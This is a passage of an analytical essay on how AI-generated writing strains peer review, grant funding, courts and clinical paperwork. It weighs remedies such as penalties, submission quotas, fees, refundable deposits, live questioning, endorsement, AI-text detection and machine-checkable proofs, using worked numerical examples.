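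But an editor who asks three experts also wants three independent opinions. In the *Nature* comparison, two AI reviewers made the same criticism about six times as often as two human reviewers did. The harm from losing independence depends on how many reviewers use AI. Suppose each human reviewer makes the right recommendation 70 percent of the time, an AI does so 75 percent of the time, and the editor follows the majority.

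| Three reports | Editor decides correctly |
|---|---|
| Three people who judge independently | 78.4% |
| Two people and one AI | 80.5% |
| Three people who all submit the same AI's verdict | 75.0% |

In this example, one AI report improves the decision, but three identical ones make it worse, even though the AI is more accurate than any single expert. Real AI reports are not identical, so the loss would be smaller. If the AI were right more than 78.4 percent of the time, even three copies would be more accurate than the independent experts. The editor would still benefit from knowing that the three reports were one opinion, which a chatbot could have provided directly, without the wait for referees.

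The other loss is accountability. An editor can ask a reviewer to defend a criticism after the authors reply, and can stop inviting someone whose advice turns out to be bad. Reviewers who haven't read the paper can only pass the question back to the chatbot. *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (Turner, 2026) accepts that AI can help improve papers, but argues that decisions about publication need an accountable editor and human reviewers whom the editor trusts. Reviewers can use AI and still take responsibility. In the ICML survey, 83 percent of reviewers who had used it said they stood behind all the substantive claims in their reviews, though they had an obvious reason to say so.

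The economist Alex Imas, whom Emi cites, expects AI reports to crowd out human judgment within a few rounds of reviewing because they take so little effort. Imas also notes that checking whether an AI report is good takes as much work as reviewing the paper. An editor who can't do that work may give every long, specific report less weight, including one that an expert spent a day writing. The expert, who wasn't paid for that day, may also lose the influence on the decision that made it seem worthwhile.

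## Penalties, quotas, fees and checks: what can replace the lost cost

The effort of producing a document once let institutions tell senders apart, limited how many documents arrived and made writers take care. Each remedy institutions have tried or proposed restores these effects only in part.

| Remedy | Sorts good from bad | Limits volume | Makes writers take care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for a proven fault | Where a check finds the fault | A little | Yes, if they have something to lose |
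| Quota | Partly, since authors pick their best work | Yes | A little |
| Flat fee | Partly, but also by wealth | Yes | No |
| Refundable deposit | As well as the reader decides on refunds | Yes | Yes |
| Live questioning | Yes | No | Yes |
| Reputation | For people with a record | Yes | For people with a record |
| Cheaper verification | For whatever it covers | No | For whatever it covers |

### Penalties

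Suppose a lawyer saves $3,000 worth of time by filing a brief without checking it. A penalty deters that lawyer only if

chance of getting caught × penalty > $3,000

If the chance of being caught is 10 percent, the penalty has to exceed $30,000 to deter this lawyer. The median fine for lawyers in Charlotin's database was $3,000, which would barely matter to this lawyer even if courts caught every careless brief. The $110,000 total in the Oregon winery case would deter at any chance above 2.7 percent, if lawyers believed it could happen to them.

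Penalties also must not fall on innocent people. If a court wrongly punishes 2 percent of careful lawyers, being careful costs an average of $3,000 plus 2 percent of the penalty, and the penalty needed to deter carelessness rises to $37,500. An invented case is a good basis for punishment because a lawyer who checks the citations will almost never file one.

The calculation fails for people who cannot pay. A plaintiff who owns $2,000 can lose at most $2,000, so a 10 percent chance of a $30,000 fine is an expected loss of $200. Courts suspend lawyers' licenses and arXiv bans authors, but such penalties work only on people who need to come back, so they wouldn't deter someone who sues once in a lifetime. The court could dismiss the case instead, but then a person with a good claim might lose it over a bad citation.

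### Quotas

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research in the United States, has used a quota since September 2025. It accepts at most six applications a year from any one principal investigator, the scientist who leads a project. NIH (2025) explained that AI tools had enabled investigators to submit more than 40 applications in one of the year's three rounds. The quota does not cover training or conference grants. It counts only applications that name the scientist as a project leader, according to Wake Forest CTSI's *Research Administration Network Update* (2026). A large laboratory could presumably submit more by naming other members as leaders.

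Volume has risen anyway. NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026) reports a record 33,640 applications for the round that ended in May 2026. The January 2027 round had passed 35,000 before the small-business deadlines. Figures in Jacobson's *Recent Developments in NIH Peer Review* (2026) put an average 2024 round at roughly 29,000 to 32,000, depending on how one counts applications that other NIH offices then handled.

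The limit was unlikely to reduce total applications much. NIH's *Apply Responsibly* (2025) reports that only 1.3 percent of applicants submitted more than six applications in 2024. If 13 of 1,000 applicants sent ten each and the others averaged 1.5, a cap of six would remove 52 of about 1,600 applications, or 3 percent. Applicants who had been sending one could still send six. The cap does prevent another scientist from submitting 40, and the total might have been even higher without it.

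AI is not the only reason applications have risen. In the post *NIH grant review when selection for funding is based on vibes* (2026), the pseudonymous biomedical researcher DrugMonkey says that success rates fell from about 20 to 13 percent in fiscal 2025, largely because NIH changed how it pays out grants. Researchers then resubmitted many good proposals that had missed out. Research POP's *ERC Starting Grant Applications Rise by 60%* (2026) reports that increase for the European Research Council's 2027 Starting Grants, but the council had also opened them to researchers up to ten years past their doctorate, instead of seven.

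NIH now reviews applications less thoroughly. Panels discuss 30 to 35 percent of them instead of about half, and applicants get a few bullet points in place of a written summary of the discussion. NIH introduced these measures after the 2025 government shutdown delayed thousands of reviews, and has kept them because of the volume of applications.

A quota that limits most authors would reduce the number of submissions and make the choice to submit informative again. Lawford (2026), in *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap*, points out that an author with a limited number of submissions will send the manuscripts they rank highest. That ranking reflects things authors know about their own work that an editor can't see. The drawback is that someone with ten excellent papers must hold some back, while someone with one poor paper can still send it.

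Some funders set quotas for universities instead of individuals. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public research funder, plans to do this more often and has already run a doctoral training competition in which each organization could lead only one bid. Salmon (2026), in *the challenges of grant assessment reform*, warns that this moves the work of selection to universities, which may have less practice at it and may favor their own established people.

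### Fees and deposits

Fees work best against people who submit in bulk. *Position* (2026) describes how someone could flood a conference with machine-written papers to exploit the fact that conferences tend to accept a fixed share of submissions. At an acceptance rate of 25 percent, 1,000 junk papers would make room for 250 more real ones, including the schemer's own. With a fee of $100 per paper, submitting the junk papers would cost $100,000. The paper notes that IJCAI, a large AI conference, adopted a submission fee for 2026, and suggests using the money to pay reviewers.

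A flat fee is much worse at sorting ordinary authors. Suppose one author's university pays the fee and a publication is worth $10,000 to them, while another pays out of a small salary and could justify spending at most $500 on a publication. With a $100 fee, the first will submit any paper with more than a 1 percent chance of acceptance. The second will submit only papers with more than a 20 percent chance, and so holds back work far better than some of what the first submits. Lawford shows that a fee high enough to reduce the load as much as a quota does can price some authors out entirely. *The Price of Submission* (2026) cites a study of accounting and finance journals whose title refers to "The Marginalizing Effect" of submission fees.

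The $405 fee for a federal lawsuit did not prevent the rise in self-filed cases, though waivers protect plaintiffs who can't afford it.

A refundable deposit comes closer to the signal in Spence's model. Suppose a journal holds $100 and returns it unless an editor finds the paper plainly unfit for review. If careful authors get the money back 90 percent of the time and careless authors 10 percent, their expected costs are $10 and $90. Careful authors must still pay the $100 upfront, and the deposit is only as fair as the editor's decisions. At *Organization Science*, teams from non-English-speaking countries had a desk-rejection rate 32 percentage points higher than other teams. If that journal kept the deposit at every desk rejection, those teams would pay an average of $32 more per paper.

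Conferences can also ask authors for work instead of money. The machine-learning conferences ICLR and NeurIPS and the language-processing conferences of the ACL require authors to supply a reviewer with each submission, according to *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026). The supply of reviewers then grows with the number of papers, and authors without money can still take part. But reviewers who serve only because it is required have little reason to be thorough, and ICML found hundreds of reviewers using chatbots against its rules.

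### Live questioning

Asking questions about a document can often distinguish someone who understands it from someone who only had AI write it. A judge can ask a lawyer at a hearing what a cited case decided, and an insurer's doctor can ask the treating doctor about the patient in a peer-to-peer call. Since October 2026, UKRI has been adopting "in-person verification, such as interviews," for higher-risk awards, but the policy is too new to have results. Meeting in person helps because a candidate on a video call can read a chatbot's answers off the screen.

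Questioning people takes time, though. An employer on Freelancer.com who questioned each of 60 applicants for 15 minutes would spend 15 hours filling a $100 job. Employers therefore question only a few people, and usually choose them based on the written material that AI has made less informative.

Qian and Yu (2026), in *Screening AI-equipped applicants*, study that earlier stage. The employer in their model sees an applicant's credentials and work history but not other qualities that matter for the job. To learn about those, the employer can require a report, such as a cover letter or a take-home assignment. Applicants can inflate their reports, and some can do so more cheaply than others for reasons that have nothing to do with the job, such as skill with AI tools. In one example, an applicant of true quality *x* who submits a report of quality *r* pays

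cost = (*r* − *x*)² / (2*θ*²)

where *θ* is skill at inflating reports. The job is worth 1 to anyone who gets it. Suppose the employer demands a report of 1.6.

| Applicant | True quality | Skill at inflating | Cost | Submits the report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Able, bad at inflating | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.28 | no |
| Less able, good at inflating | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.98 | yes |

The requirement attracts the wrong applicants. Qian and Yu prove that as applicants differ more in this skill, the best hiring rule, judged by both applicants' costs and the quality of hires, approaches hiring on credentials and work history alone. The employer can hire people with strong records directly and still let some others qualify through a demanding report, but the share of jobs filled through reports shrinks toward zero.

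An employer who cares only about the quality of hires may keep requiring reports that no longer affect who gets the job, because the applicants bear the burden. In the paper's most extreme example, applicants spend nearly the whole value of the jobs on reports, and the employer could drop the requirement and hire exactly the same people.

The result assumes that, among applicants with similar records, skill at inflating a report is unrelated to ability. That may not always be true. In the pitch experiments by Cowgill and colleagues, experts from non-English-speaking countries gained more from ChatGPT than non-experts did, so reports from such applicants could remain useful.

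Hiring people only on their track record shuts out those who don't have one yet. Qian and Yu describe a related model by Ashlagi and colleagues in which a fairly cheap assessment, placed between the paper application and the full evaluation, gives inexperienced applicants another chance. This assessment might be a supervised ten-minute task. It should not reward fluent speech, because that would bring back the disadvantage that AI had removed for people writing in a second language.

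### Reputation and endorsement

Readers can also save time by judging a document by who sent it. arXiv has long required many first-time authors to get an endorsement from an established researcher in their field. Since October 2025, its computer science section has accepted survey articles, which summarize other people's research, only after they pass peer review. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (Ma, 2026) notes that AI had made such articles too easy to write. The rule saves arXiv's moderators work but shifts it to journals and conferences, which also have too many submissions.

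An endorsement is informative only if endorsers have something to lose. If anyone who vouched for a bad author lost the right to endorse on arXiv, established researchers would look more carefully at the people who asked for their endorsement. But a researcher gains almost nothing by helping a stranger, so even a small risk of losing that right would be reason to refuse newcomers without contacts, whether they are good or bad.

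Institutions can limit this harm by using labor-intensive checks on people without a track record. A journal could check every reference and rerun the analysis in an author's first paper, then check later papers at random. Galdin's suggestion of hiring a freelancer for the first 10 percent of a project follows the same idea.

### AI-text detection and disclosure

Some institutions try to restore the old signal by checking whether a person did the writing. NIH refuses applications "substantially developed by AI" and says it uses detection software to find them. If it discovers AI use after an award, it may end the grant or refer the matter for a misconduct inquiry. NIH receives around 90,000 applications a year, so a detector with a 1 percent false positive rate could wrongly flag up to 900 of them. Detectors work much better for estimating how common AI writing is, because researchers can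 measure the error rate on documents that predate AI writing tools and correct for it.

Universities have added certification requirements. The University of California, San Francisco, requires investigators to certify that an NIH application is their own original work and was not substantially developed by AI, according to UCSF's *NOT-OD-25-132 AI and Submission Limits Guidance for NIH Applications*. Applicants still have a reason to use AI. *The Rise of Large Language Models* (2026) examined confidential proposals from two large US universities for 2023 to 2025, mostly from before the rule. Among NIH proposals by the same investigator, those with high AI involvement were about 4 percentage points more likely to be funded than those with low involvement. The study found no clear link at the National Science Foundation. Investigators may have used AI more on their better ideas, so AI may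 not have caused the difference.

Journal rules that require authors to disclose AI use have had little visible effect. *In the AI era, the human struggle* (2026), by the business scholar Ian Richardson, reports on a study of 5.2 million abstracts. By early 2025, 70 percent of the journals had AI policies, most of which required disclosure, but authors used AI just as much in those journals as in the others. Among 164,000 full papers, fewer than 0.1 percent of those published since 2023 disclosed any AI use.

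Authors have a reason to hide AI use if editors think less of papers that disclose it and can't tell when an author has kept quiet. Disclosure then penalizes only honest authors, which is the reverse of what a useful signal does. If editors didn't mind AI use, authors would have less reason to hide it, but disclosure wouldn't help editors choose papers. Even a truthful disclosure doesn't show whether the paper is right.

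### Cheaper checks and AI screening

Better checks also reduce the penalty needed to deter people. If software that looks up every citation raised the chance of catching an invented case from 10 to 90 percent, the penalty needed to deter the lawyer in the first example would fall from $30,000 to about $3,300. Many more people could afford to pay that, so courts could impose it without ruining them.

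You, Cao and Gurevych (2026), in *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI*, model what happens when the capacity to check does not grow with the number of papers. Reviewers check a share *q* of papers thoroughly and judge the rest by appearance. The correlation between a paper's score and its true quality is then

correlation = 1 / √(1 + (1 − *q*)² × *r*)

where *r* is the variance of the errors in quick judgments divided by the variance of true quality. Authors divide their effort between real work and polish, and polish pays off only in papers that nobody checks. Suppose reviewers can check 500 papers, *r* is 1, the first bit of real work returns 1, and polish returns 1.2 in an unchecked paper.

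| Papers submitted | Share checked | Correlation of score and quality | Expected return on polish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 50% | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| 2,000 | 25% | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 4,000 | 12.5% | 0.75 | 1.05 |

In the last row, polish raises scores more than even the first bit of real work does for the same effort, so authors who care only about scores stop doing real work. Scores still track quality fairly well just before this happens, so a journal could look healthy until then. Real authors also care about being right, and editors catch some bad papers at a glance, so the danger is probably smaller than in the model.

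You et al. conclude that AI should run checks, such as comparing a paper with its code, and should not imitate reviewers' scores. UKRI is starting with imitation, in a trial that will compare AI's conclusions about past applications with the decisions people made. This is a safe way to begin because it can't harm applicants, but an AI that matches past decisions may have learned to reward the same polish that people did.

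In a 2026 funding call, CRANE, which distributes UKRI money for cybersecurity research, used AI to reject half of the applications before any person had seen them, according to Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026). After a backlash from applicants, it agreed to reassess all the applications, as Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026) reports. If people do this without seeing the AI's decisions, the reassessment could show how many good proposals the AI rejected. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* proposes a milder version, an optional AI check that returns papers that aren't ready for review.

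Courts are more cautious about turning people away. ACEDS's *Rising Pro Se Filings Push Federal Courts to Examine Case Management* says federal judges want better case management and safe technology for self-represented litigants rather than tighter limits on who may file.

Authors could also make their work easier to check. Ma proposes that they submit each paper with a "blueprint" that links every claim to its evidence, assumptions and definitions. The author does this once, and every later reader spends less time digging the argument out of the prose. An AI can fill in a blueprint too, but a reader can test one link without reading the whole paper. *Ignore the Writing* (Kostakos, 2026) proposes that people read only a 1,500-word brief and decide whether the research is worth pursuing, while AI models verify an appendix of any length. Both proposals need good automatic checks. Ma considers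 current ones weak at finding serious errors, though the best system in Litvak's newer test of psychology papers caught 71 of 100.

### Proofs that a machine can check

Mathematics already has a check that makes the author's effort almost irrelevant. To use a proof checker such as Lean, someone writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a small program checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. Anyone can rerun the check, and the result doesn't depend on whether a professor, a student or a chatbot wrote the proof.

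In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model, far more than referees could read in a reasonable time. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. About 45 percent of the manuscripts, or roughly 325, came with proof code that a computer can check, according to *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from the Xena Project, a blog on computer-checked mathematics. A reader can be confident that the formal theorems in those manuscripts are true without trusting OpenAI or reading the proofs, but someone still has to check the other 400 or so for mistakes such as sign errors.

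A proof checker does not verify that the formal theorem matches the paper's English statement. It will accept a proof that every even prime number greater than 2 is divisible by 7, because there are no such numbers. A subtle mistake in a definition can make an impressive theorem just as empty, so an expert still has to read the definitions and the final statement, which usually takes much less time than reading the proof. The check also does not show whether the result is new, interesting or useful, and mathematicians often read proofs for ideas they can use elsewhere. With 722 manuscripts to choose from, deciding which ones deserve attention may take longer than finding out which are correct.

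### Why most legal and clinical claims are different

A proof checker tests whether a conclusion follows from its premises, but people in court mostly argue about the premises themselves. A homeowner who paid for a bathroom that was never built needs a contract, photographs and perhaps a witness to prove it, and the contractor may tell a different story. Even when both sides agree on the facts, they may disagree about whether an earlier case is similar enough to apply. Competent judges can differ on that, and no formal rule determines which of them is right.

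Clinical documents describe events that the reader did not see. Software can confirm that a note supports a billing code, but not that the doctor examined the patient's abdomen. It also cannot settle whether a treatment is "medically necessary", because that standard is too loose.

You and colleagues propose comparing such checks by dividing each one's price by how decisive it is on a scale from 0 to 1. A $1,000 check that settles the question scores 1, so its effective cost is $1,000. A $200 chart review that scores 0.1 has an effective cost of $2,000 because it leaves so much doubt.

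Software can still check parts of these documents, such as whether a quotation appears in the cited opinion, whether a blood count fits a diagnosis of anemia and whether two records give the same date. Judges and clinicians could then spend their time on questions that need judgment. But careless writers will soon learn to pass whatever the software tests, so institutions should also have a person check a random sample of documents in full.
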